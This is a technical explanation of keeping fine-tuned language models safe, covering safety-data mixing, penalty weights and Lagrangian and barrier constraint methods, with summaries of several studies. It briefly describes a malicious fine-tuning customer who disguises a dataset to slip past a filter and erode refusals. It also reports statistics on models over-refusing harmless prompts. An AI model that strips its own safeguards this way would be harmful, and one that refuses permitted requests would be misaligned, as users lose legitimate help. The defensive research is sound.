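Replacing the constraint $S(\theta) \le c$ with a penalty $\lambda(S(\theta) - c)$ of fixed weight $\lambda$ removes the threshold's effect on training, because $-\lambda c$ is the same for every model. The exact minimiser of task loss plus penalty does solve a constrained problem, because no model with an equal or lower $S$ has a lower task loss. But the threshold in that problem is the value of $S$ the minimiser reaches, which the developer only learns after training. Some trade-offs between task loss and $S$ may also be unreachable with any fixed $\lambda$.

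Raising the weight at least moves $S$ in the right direction. Let $\theta_1$ be the minimiser for weight $\lambda_1$ and $\theta_2$ the minimiser for a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each does at least as well as the other on its own objective, and adding those two inequalities gives:

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\left(S(\theta_2) - S(\theta_1)\right) \le 0$$

So, for exact minimisers, the larger weight never gives a higher loss on the added examples. This result does not extend to the model's answers to new prompts.

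### Short responses carry less weight

The weight $p/(1-p)$ assumes that every example counts equally, whatever its length. Training code often averages over all the response tokens in a batch instead, so that a response of 200 tokens counts a hundred times as much as a response of two. If the added responses have $T_S$ tokens on average and the task responses $T_L$, the weight on the loss per token becomes:

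$$\lambda_{\text{token}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{T_S}{T_L}$$

Suppose tickets make up 10% of the company's dataset, a department name takes two tokens and a JSON object takes 80. The weight on the tickets is then 0.0028 instead of 0.11. To get back to 0.11 by adding tickets alone, the company would have to make them 82% of the dataset. It would do better to average the loss within each response first, or to multiply the loss on tickets by 40. (Adding up the loss over each response, without dividing by its length, favours long responses in the same way as pooling the tokens.)

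Differences in length can also increase the weight on the added examples. If the task is multiple choice with two-token answers and the added examples are 60-token refusals, a 10% share gives a weight of 3.3. The same reported share can therefore correspond to very different penalties.

### How much safety data a model needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples could make a large difference. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca examples, equivalent to weights from 0.005 to 0.1 if every example counts equally. The models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, were trained with LoRA. Because they were base models with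 no refusal behaviour to preserve, the safety data had to teach them to refuse.

When LLaMA 7B was trained without safety data, 44 of its first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

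The largest amount of safety data also made the model over-cautious, which those benchmarks did not measure. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, from an early version of the XSTest test. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of them. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

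The saved version kept for each model was the one with the lowest loss on 500 examples drawn at random from the training data. When the training data included 500 safety examples, only about 12 of the examples used for this selection would concern safety, so a version with weak refusals could easily have been kept.

Over-refusal does not always rise with the amount of safety data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model on safety examples alone. Increasing the number of examples from 600 to 1,000 cut unsafe answers from 2.75% to 1.00%, while a further increase to 1,800 cut them only to 0.70%. Over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. The models and tests differ from those of 2023, so the numbers are not comparable, but a developer evidently can't assume that an amount of safety data that is safe for one model is safe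 for another.

The wording of the safety prompts also mattered. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. Refusals learned from questions such as "How do I break into a house?" carried over only partly to instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", even though the two requests are equivalent.

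### Safety examples in the format of the task

Eiras and colleagues based a method on this sensitivity to wording. They gave a second language model four examples of the user's task data and one from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data, and had it rewrite the safety example in the style of the task data while keeping the content of the safe answer. For a multiple-choice dataset, a harmful request might become a question with options, followed by a refusal.

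Their main concern was a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service who rewrites an ordinary dataset as instructions to obey, in a form that still looks harmless to a filter. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B on datasets manipulated in this way and compared the rewritten safety examples with plain ones and with the 100 longest plain ones. Safety data made up half of each mixture. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that the model followed under one of the strongest manipulations:

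| Task data | No safety data | Plain safety data | 100 longest | Rewritten to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 84.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79.8% | 77.1% | 72.9% | 0.2% |

Plain safety data achieved almost nothing on PIQA, even with a share of one half, which is a weight of 1. Under a milder manipulation of PIQA, it raised harmful answers from 8.3% to 25.2%. The rewritten data usually kept harmful answers below 5% with a share of only 1%, or about a hundredth of the weight. It worked better because the model saw refusals in the same format as the rest of its training data.

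The advantage was specific to manipulated data. When Eiras and colleagues used the standard prompts for these tasks, the models followed none of the harmful instructions even without safety data. With the same prompts, plain safety data did better on a second test, of harmful questions, giving 0% to 3% harmful answers compared with 9% to 19% for the rewritten data. Models trained with the rewritten data also tended to refuse more harmless prompts than the alternatives, though fewer than the original model, which refused 78%. Task accuracy fell slightly, for example from 81.2% to 80.6% on PIQA with the standard prompts.

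The method also worked on GPT-3.5, which customers can fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service. Fine-tuning on manipulated PIQA data raised harmful answers from 0% to 56.0%. Adding 10% plain safety data reduced this to 23.9%, and adding 10% rewritten safety data reduced it to 0%. Task accuracy with the rewritten data was slightly higher than without safety data.

### Which examples to add

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary developer needs such protection for well-defined tasks. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and concluded, contrary to Eiras and colleagues, that honest users are likely to produce harmful models by accident. Two experimental differences explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues included a Mistral model that already complied with 65.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark before fine-tuning,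 and they tried a learning rate ten times higher than the usual $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The higher rate increased the damage in most cases but also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for the task has a reason to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues then added random samples from three public safety datasets. The results varied widely between models and tasks, and some mixtures made the model less safe. To find out why, they sorted harmful prompts by whether the model already refused them. They paired every prompt with the same nine-word refusal, so response length could not explain any difference. All three models gave harmful answers less often after training on prompts they had answered harmfully than after training on prompts they had refused.

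The selection method refines this idea with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. It averages the hidden states at the end of known refusals, does the same for known harmful answers, and scores any response by how much closer it lies to the refusal average than to the harmful one. An example ranks highly if its reference answer scores far above the model's own answer. With 1% added data from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers about harmful topics, this selection cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 13.7%, from 59.2% under random sampling, averaged over the seven tasks.

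Part of that gain may come from leaving out bad examples. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, mixed 10% safety data into five tasks and found that random BeaverTails examples made three of four models much more harmful. They compared BeaverTails and Aegis, another public set, with examples that each model had generated for itself. For those, they prompted the model to write safety-related questions and answer them, then used a second model to find unsafe answers and had these revised. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks and three runs each:

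| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

The revisions account for most of the benefit on Llama 3. After fine-tuning on the model's raw answers, 5.91% of its responses were harmful. Deleting the unsafe examples reduced this to 4.99%, while revising them reduced it to 0.58%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model gains most from prompts it previously got wrong. Most task accuracies changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

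When Fang and colleagues raised the share of this data towards 30%, harmful answers often increased again. On one set of adversarial prompts, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on school mathematics. They suggest that adding a large volume of data brings in noise. Their sampling may also explain the increase. They aimed for equal numbers of revised and unrevised examples, but unsafe answers were usually less than a tenth of what the models generated, so at larger shares they may have run out of unsafe answers to revise.

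General safety data can also fail to cover the harm at all. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice about private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The share of unacceptable answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model.

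Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, a weight of 4, did not reliably reduce the problem. Adding 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions, a weight of 0.05, brought the rate back to about its original level. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted data, because Bakman and colleagues drew those 50 examples from the same generated set as the test questions. A developer would also have to know beforehand that advice about research data endangers privacy.

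### Penalty weight, proxy data and overlap in theory

Chen and colleagues derive bounds on how well data mixing can preserve safety and how much task performance it sacrifices. They minimise the task loss while keeping the loss on proxy safety data, a stand-in for the data that first made the model safe, at or below $\epsilon_1$. They then replace this constraint with a penalty of fixed weight $\lambda$, which makes the problem equivalent to data mixing.

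Write $D_s$ and $\mu_s$ for the distributions of the original safety prompts and responses, $\hat{D}$ and $\hat{\mu}$ for those of the proxy data, and $D_f$ and $\mu_f$ for those of the task data. The safety gap $G_s$ and the task gap $G_f$ are the model's losses on the original safety data and on the task data, each minus its unavoidable part. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The first theorem bounds the safety gap of any exact minimiser:

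$$G_s(\theta) \le O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\!\left(\mathrm{TV}(\hat{D}, D_s)\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\!\left[\mathrm{TV}(\mu_s, \hat{\mu})\right]\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s \,\|\, \hat{\mu})\right]\right)$$

Each $O$ omits a constant factor. The first term shrinks as the weight grows. The second measures how far the proxy prompts differ from the original ones, and the last two measure how far the responses differ. No weight removes these three terms. For example, if the proxy data contains no privacy questions, giving that data a larger share cannot make up for their absence.

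The $1/\lambda$ term comes from comparing the trained model with one that reproduces the proxy responses exactly. Let $\hat{S}$ be the loss on the proxy data. The trained model has the lowest total, so:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \hat{S}(\theta) \le L(\hat{\mu}) + \lambda \hat{S}(\hat{\mu}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{S}(\theta) - \hat{S}(\hat{\mu}) \le \frac{L(\hat{\mu}) - L(\theta)}{\lambda}$$

If the numerator has a fixed upper limit, the excess loss on the proxy data falls in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The paper's assumption does not guarantee that limit. It only requires the log probability of any response to be at most a constant $C_p$, and $C_p = 0$ always satisfies this because a log probability is never above zero. The proof's bound on the excess, $2C_p/\lambda$, would then be zero for any positive weight $\lambda$.

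The argument requires log probabilities to be bounded from below, so that no response has a loss above some constant $C$. The bound on the excess then becomes $C/\lambda$, which still depends on the weight $\lambda$. But $C$ is large. A response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 139, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound would be at least 1,390. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it isn't useful for predicting how safe a particular model will be.

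The second theorem concerns the task:

$$G_f(\theta) \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(\hat{D}) \,\cap\, \mathrm{supp}(D_f)} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat{\mu}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \mu_f(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The sum runs over prompts that can occur in both datasets. If a locksmith's training data pair a question about opening a lock with instructions, and the safety data pair the same question with a refusal, no model can fit both. A larger weight then allows a greater loss on the task. If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the safety data do not increase the task loss.

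That zero depends on the model being very flexible. The proof compares the trained model with one that follows the task data on task prompts and the safety data on all others. Chen and colleagues assume that the model can fit each dataset, but this doesn't ensure that a single set of weights can fit both. A small adapter may have to fit one dataset less well to fit the other better, even when the prompts are entirely different. Both theorems also give only upper bounds on the gaps, so they can't prove that a gain in safety must reduce accuracy.

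### Limiting the distance from the original weights

Chen and colleagues' other case uses no safety data. The developer minimises the task loss but keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon_2$ of the safe model's weights $\theta_s$. If the safety loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance inside that region, then:

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + K\epsilon_2$$

With $K = 2$ and a radius of 0.05 (invented figures), the safety loss can rise by at most 0.1. However, $K$ depends on the original safety data, which the developer may not have.

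For the task, they consider what a single gradient step from $\theta_s$ would achieve. If $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at $\theta_s$ and $M$ limits how quickly that gradient changes, a step of size $1/M$ lowers the loss by at least $\|g\|^2/(2M)$. The best model in the region must do at least as well:

$$G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_s) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2M}$$

This holds only if the step stays inside the region, which requires $\|g\|/M \le \epsilon_2$. The theorem omits this condition, so as stated it guarantees the same improvement even when the radius is almost zero. If the step is too long, the largest step that stays inside the region lowers the loss by at least $\epsilon_2\|g\|/2$. The guaranteed improvement then shrinks with the radius, as does the limit on lost safety.

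### The experiments on Llama-2-7B

Chen and colleagues tested both cases on the base version of Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original safety data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model with LoRA on 20,000 examples from another dataset, using penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9, which correspond to shares from 9% to 47%.

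To test the effect of the proxy responses, they used two versions of Alpaca with the same prompts. One had answers from GPT-4, like Orca, and the other had answers from an older OpenAI model. The GPT-4 version preserved the Orca loss better at every positive weight, and Orca itself did better still. For overlap, they compared different tasks with Orca as the proxy. Training on code changes, whose prompts look little like Orca's, left the smallest gap on the task, and training on Alpaca left a larger one. Limiting the distance from the original weights could keep the Orca loss low but held back learning of the task more than mixing did. (They enforced this limit softly too, with a fixed penalty on the squared distance.)

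The "safety gap" here is the average loss on 20,000 training examples from Orca, a dataset of general instructions such as summaries and reasoning problems. The experiments did not test the models on harmful requests. The results support the claim that similar data helps a model keep its earlier behaviour, but they do not show whether this holds for refusals, where a small rise in average loss can hide a large change.

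Fang and colleagues provide better evidence on refusals, because the developers of OLMo 2 published its original safety data. Mixing in 10% of that data left 0.60% of answers harmful, about the same as the 0.50% for self-generated data. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, the self-generated responses scored 0.65 against the originals, while those in Aegis and BeaverTails scored 0.22 and 0.27. The closest substitute worked best, as the theorem suggests. But BeaverTails led to more than five times as many harmful answers as Aegis, even though its responses were slightly closer to the originals, so a developer can't judge a safety dataset by its general resemblance to the original.

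### A cheap method with no threshold to meet

Mixing remains attractive because it requires no change to the training code and doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model afterwards. The added examples can also be a small share of the training set. Bianchi and colleagues' 500 examples made up only 2.4% of theirs. Mixing works even for customers of a closed fine-tuning service, who can upload a file but can't alter the objective, as the GPT-3.5 experiment showed.

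Training can finish normally even when the model fails the requirement. Suppose a developer allows harmful answers to at most 5% of harmful requests. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, with the same method and the same 10% share, Llama 3 answered 0.58% of harmful requests harmfully and Mistral 13.68%, so only Llama 3 would pass. The training objective does not distinguish the two cases, and after a failed test the developer cannot know whether a larger share will reduce the harmful answers or increase them.

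## Adjusting the weight of each constraint during training

Training can adjust the weight of each constraint as it runs. The algorithm measures the constraint repeatedly, raises the weight while the model breaks the threshold, and lowers it once the model meets the threshold by a margin. A weight adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier. This is a form of hard enforcement because training works towards a stated threshold, although it may not reach it. By contrast, a developer who mixes safety examples into the training data chooses their share in advance and learns only afterwards whether it was large enough.

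### From a threshold to a weight

As before, $L(\theta)$ is the task loss, and each constraint function $C_i(\theta)$ must not exceed zero. For the email assistant, $C_1$ might be the mean loss on support tickets minus a limit of 0.40. The Lagrangian adds every constraint function to the task loss, each with its own multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i C_i(\theta)$$

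For any one setting of the multipliers, this is a fixed penalty. To recover the constraints, give the multipliers whatever values make the total largest for the model in question. If the model breaks a constraint, $C_i$ is positive and the total grows without limit as $\lambda_i$ grows. If the model meets every constraint, no term can add anything, and the largest total is the task loss itself:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \begin{cases} L(\theta) & \text{if } C_i(\theta) \le 0 \text{ for every } i \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

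Minimising this quantity over the weights is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

Training can't use infinite multipliers, so it moves towards the solution in small steps. Each round updates the model and then the multipliers:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla L(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla C_i(\theta)\right), \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda C_i(\theta)\right)$$

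Here $\eta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ are step sizes. In optimisation, the model's weights are the primal variables and the multipliers are the dual variables, so this procedure is called primal-dual training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that with $\eta_\lambda = 0$ the multipliers stay constant and the procedure reduces to training with a fixed penalty. Updating the multipliers adds little training time. In the paper's two timed experiments, both on small models, constrained training took 5.2% and 1.6% longer than training with a fixed penalty.

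The multiplier update needs only the value of the constraint function, not its gradient. The company could therefore update the multiplier using the measured share of misrouted tickets, and use the ticket loss as a smooth substitute for that share when updating the model.

### A worked example

As an example, a model has a single weight $\theta$, a task loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$ and the constraint $\theta \le 1$. Minimising the task loss alone gives $\theta = 2$, and the constrained solution is $\theta = 1$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the constraint, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta - 2 + \lambda$. Training starts at $\theta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0$, and both step sizes are 0.5.

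In the first round the gradient is zero, so $\theta$ stays at 2. It exceeds the limit by 1, and the multiplier rises to 0.5. In the second round the gradient is 0.5, which moves $\theta$ to 1.75. The violation is still 0.75, so the multiplier rises by 0.375 to 0.875. In the third round the gradient is 0.625, $\theta$ falls to 1.44 and the multiplier rises to 1.09. Training then continues as follows:

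| Round | $\theta$ | Constraint value $\theta - 1$ | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 0.89 | −0.11 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.98 |

The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is still too high when $\theta$ reaches the limit, and $\theta$ overshoots. The multiplier then falls, and after 20 rounds both it and $\theta$ are within 0.01 of their final value of 1.

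At the solution, the model meets the constraint exactly and the multiplier is positive. Had the limit been $\theta \le 3$, the task alone would have satisfied it, and the multiplier would have stayed at zero. This either-or condition is called complementary slackness, and it holds for every constraint at a solution that the Lagrangian method can reach:

$$\lambda_i\, C_i(\theta) = 0$$

Unlike with a fixed penalty, a requirement that the model meets with room to spare therefore has no influence on the final weights.

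The final multiplier also shows roughly how much the task loss would fall per unit increase in the limit. In the example it is 1, so relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.1 should lower the task loss by about 0.1, and it does fall from 0.5 to 0.405. If the email assistant's multipliers ended at 2.0 for tickets and 0.1 for injections, a small change to the ticket limit would affect the summaries more than an equal change to the injection limit, measured in the units of each constraint function. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can satisfy the constraint.

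### Oscillation and the choice of step size

With a much larger multiplier step, the same example never converges. If $\eta_\lambda$ is 8, the first violation raises the multiplier to 8, the next model step moves $\theta$ to −2, and the multiplier drops back to zero. After a few rounds, $\theta$ keeps jumping between values near 1.5, −0.1 and 0.9, so whether the finished model meets the constraint depends on when training stops. A step that is too small makes convergence slow. With $\eta_\lambda = 0.01$, $\theta$ is still about 1.37 after 100 rounds.

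Oscillation can occur even with small steps. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with the objective $xy$, where one variable is updated to raise the objective and the other to lower it. The solution is at zero, but when both variables are updated at once with step size $a$, they circle the solution, and each update multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$. With a step of 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per update, or by a factor of about 145 after 1,000 updates. In problems of this kind, the theory for plain primal-dual updates generally guarantees only that the average over all rounds approaches the solution. This guarantee is of limited use to developers because they normally deploy the last version of a model.

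Small batches give noisy estimates of the failure rate. Suppose the assistant follows exactly 1% of injected instructions, which is the limit, and training checks 64 emails per round. About 53% of batches will contain no failures, and the rest will show a failure rate of at least 1.6%. The multiplier therefore changes every round even though the true rate is exactly at the limit. A small step size or a moving average reduces these fluctuations, but also makes the multiplier respond more slowly when the true rate changes.

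Findings differ on how sensitive learned multipliers are to the step size. Dhillon and colleagues found them extremely sensitive to the learning rate when they fine-tuned a language model. Ramirez and colleagues found them much less sensitive on a much easier problem, which was to classify 400 points with a linear model while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at or above 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as multiplier step sizes and as fixed penalty weights. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the probability to within one percentage point of the target, with an accuracy of 84%. None of the penalty weights came that close, and the best of them, 2.15, gave a probability of 75% and an accuracy of 74%.

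The comparison shows how much easier the step size was to choose than the penalty weight, but a suitable weight probably existed. Successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, which lies between two of the weights Ramirez and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. They also computed the constraint on all the data at every step, which removed the batch noise that makes multipliers hard to tune in a language model.

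### A model that no weight selects

On some problems a finer search cannot help. Suppose training could produce one of three models, and the constraint value must be at most 0.5:

| Model | Task loss | Constraint value | Total with weight $\lambda$ on the constraint value | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | $1.0 + 0.9\lambda$ | No |
| B | 1.6 | 0.5 | $1.6 + 0.5\lambda$ | Yes |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | $2.0$ | Yes |

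B is the best feasible model. For B to have a lower total than A, the weight must exceed 1.5, because $0.4\lambda$ has to make up for a difference of 0.6 in task loss. For B to have a lower total than C, the weight must be below 0.8. No number satisfies both conditions. A has the lowest total for any weight below 1.11, and C for any weight above it. At 1.11 they tie at 2.0, while B's total is 2.16. (Subtracting the threshold from the constraint value would not change the ranking.)

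Learning the multiplier does not solve this problem. If each round selects the model with the lowest total, it selects A while the multiplier is below 1.11. A exceeds the threshold by 0.4, so the multiplier rises until training selects C. C is 0.5 below the threshold, so the multiplier falls again, and training alternates between the two and never selects B. Over a long run, training selects A in five rounds out of nine, because the rises and falls cancel at that ratio.

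The best total that any multiplier can guarantee is a lower bound on the task loss of the constrained solution. With the threshold subtracted, it is:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \min\left(1.0 + 0.4\lambda,\; 1.6,\; 2.0 - 0.5\lambda\right) \approx 1.44$$

The constrained solution, B, has a task loss of 1.6. The difference of 0.16 is the duality gap. This gap is zero for convex problems in which some model strictly satisfies the constraints, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights.

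The figure of 1.44 is the average task loss of a system that answers with A five times out of nine and with C otherwise. This random mixture has an average constraint value of exactly 0.5 and a lower task loss than B, and the duality gap is the difference between those two losses. But a company that deploys a single model has to choose either A, which breaks the threshold, or C, which gives up more task performance than necessary. A single model flexible enough to imitate the mixture would do at least as well as the mixture on both measures, if they are cross-entropy losses or average scores of generated text, so the gap tends to matter less for very flexible models than for small ones.

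Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version of the problem. The model has a single parameter $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, the task loss is $\cos x$, and $\sin x$ must not exceed a threshold between 0 and 1. Every fixed constraint weight drives $x$ to one end of the interval, so the model either ignores the constraint or satisfies it with the highest possible task loss. Plain multiplier updates also fail, because $x$ oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end.

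### Squaring the violation

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds the square of the violation to the total. For one constraint with multiplier $\lambda$ and a coefficient $\rho > 0$, the model minimises:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{1}{4\rho}\left[\max\left(0,\; \lambda + 2\rho\, C(\theta)\right)^2 - \lambda^2\right]$$

When the model breaks the constraint, the added part equals $\lambda C + \rho C^2$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the added part is $\rho C^2$ when the model breaks the constraint and zero otherwise.

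Apply this to the three models with the multiplier at zero. A exceeds the threshold by 0.4, so its total is $1.0 + 0.16\rho$. B and C incur no penalty, and their totals are 1.6 and 2.0. B has the lowest total as soon as:

$$1.0 + 0.16\rho > 1.6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > 3.75$$

The square makes this possible because a surplus does not reduce the total. C's margin of 0.5 gave it a lower total under the linear weight but has no effect here. A positive multiplier reduces the coefficient that B needs. With $\lambda = 1$, any $\rho$ above 1.25 is enough.

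A squared penalty alone generally leaves a small violation. In the one-weight example with $\rho = 5$ and no multiplier, the minimum is at $\theta = 1.09$, because the penalty is too flat near the limit to outweigh the task loss. Raising $\rho$ to 50 reduces the excess to 0.01, but the objective becomes very steep on one side of the limit, so gradient steps have to be smaller. The multiplier removes the excess without a larger $\rho$. After each minimisation, the method adds $2\rho C(\theta)$ to the multiplier. The first update raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.91 and moves the minimum to 1.008, and the second raises it to 0.99 and moves the minimum to 1.0008.

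The squared term also damps oscillation. In the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian, the weight on the constraint's gradient is $\max(0, \lambda + 2\rho C(\theta))$, which adds the current violation to the past violations accumulated in $\lambda$. As soon as the model meets the constraint, $2\rho C(\theta)$ turns negative and reduces the weight before $\lambda$ itself falls. Engineers call this combination proportional-integral (PI) control and use it to steady machinery. By damping the multiplier updates this way, Ramirez and colleagues reached the constrained solution to the sine and cosine problem at every threshold they tested.

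*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* relies on a related technique, optimistic updates. In its experiments, the multiplier moves along $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the gradient that would normally update it. For a multiplier updated directly, that gradient is the current violation, and adding up these steps gives:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(2C_s - C_{s-1}\right) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} C_s + C_t - C_0$$

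The result is again the accumulated violations plus the current one. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent and uses this to extend the augmented Lagrangian's guarantees to dual optimistic ascent. The equivalence holds only when training takes a single gradient step on the model between multiplier updates. Otherwise, optimistic updates may miss some constrained solutions that the augmented Lagrangian can reach.

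### A barrier in place of a learned multiplier

L3Ms (Lagrange Large Language Models), the method of Dhillon and colleagues, have no multiplier to learn. They add a logarithmic barrier to the task loss, a function that rises steeply as the model approaches the threshold from the permitted side. A pure logarithm would be undefined for a model that breaks the constraint, as most models do at the start of training, so the barrier continues as a straight line. With a strength parameter $\nu > 0$ and constraint value $z$:

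$$B_\nu(z) = \begin{cases} -\nu \log(-z) & \text{if } z \le -\nu^2 \\ z/\nu + \nu - 2\nu\log\nu & \text{if } z > -\nu^2 \end{cases}$$

The objective is the task loss plus the average barrier over the $m$ constraints. Its gradient has the same form as the gradient of the Lagrangian, with the weight on each constraint given by:

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\nu}{m\,\max\left(-C_i(\theta),\, \nu^2\right)}$$

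For a single constraint, this implied multiplier takes the following values:

| $\nu$ | Constraint met with a margin of 0.2 | Constraint broken by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1,000 |

As $\nu$ shrinks, the weight on a satisfied constraint goes to zero and the weight on a violated one grows without limit. Complementary slackness therefore follows from the formula and does not have to be learned during training. The weight also depends only on the current model, so past violations cannot keep it too high.

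In the one-weight example, the barrier stops $\theta$ at 0.91 when $\nu$ is 0.1 and at 0.99 when $\nu$ is 0.01. It approaches the limit from the permitted side, whereas the squared penalty approached it from the other side. Because the barrier is curved, it can also select model B from the three candidates. At $\nu = 0.05$, the totals are 9.35 for A, 1.95 for B and 2.03 for C.

The objective is unstable if training starts with a very small $\nu$, so Dhillon and colleagues reduced $\nu$ gradually from 1 to $10^{-6}$, taking one gradient step at each value. The classical method minimises the objective fully before each reduction, and they state that their shortcut is not guaranteed to converge. They estimated each constraint value with a moving average over batches. At every step they flipped a coin to decide whether to work on the task or on the constraints, which let them limit the size of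 the two gradients separately. Late in training, when $\nu$ is smallest, the formula gives a broken constraint a weight of up to a million. This implied multiplier overstates the constraint's effect on the model because the size of the gradient is limited.

### What the barrier achieved on LLaMA-7B

Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 340,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations. In the first set of runs they required the mean length of the generated answers to lie within a range, which takes two constraints, one for each end. All ten ranges they tried produced a mean inside the range on held-out prompts. Seven of them, with the unconstrained model for comparison, gave these results:

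| Required mean length (tokens) | Measured mean length | Mean task loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50 to 100 | 81.3 | 0.804 |
| 100 to 150 | 120.7 | 0.804 |
| 50 to 75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75 to 100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100 to 125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125 to 150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |
| 87.5 to 100 | 92.7 | 0.809 |

(Dhillon and colleagues call the last column perplexity, but their formula is the cross-entropy per token.) Two of the ranges contain the unconstrained model's answer length, so they tested little. The range from 50 to 75 is a real test because the model had to shorten its answers by nearly half. The task loss rose by only 0.002, probably because it is measured on the answers in the dataset and depends very little on the few predictions that decide where a generated answer ends.

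The constraint applies only to the mean answer length, so a model that gave half its answers in 14 tokens and half in 115 would also satisfy the range of 50 to 75 tokens.

In the second set of runs, Dhillon and colleagues compared the barrier with learned multipliers. The model had to reach minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, given by two other models they had trained on human comparisons. Both methods met the thresholds, but the learned multipliers overshot them and ended with task losses of at least 0.822, compared with 0.804 to 0.820 for the barrier. One would expect this result if the multipliers rose early and had not come back down when training ended.

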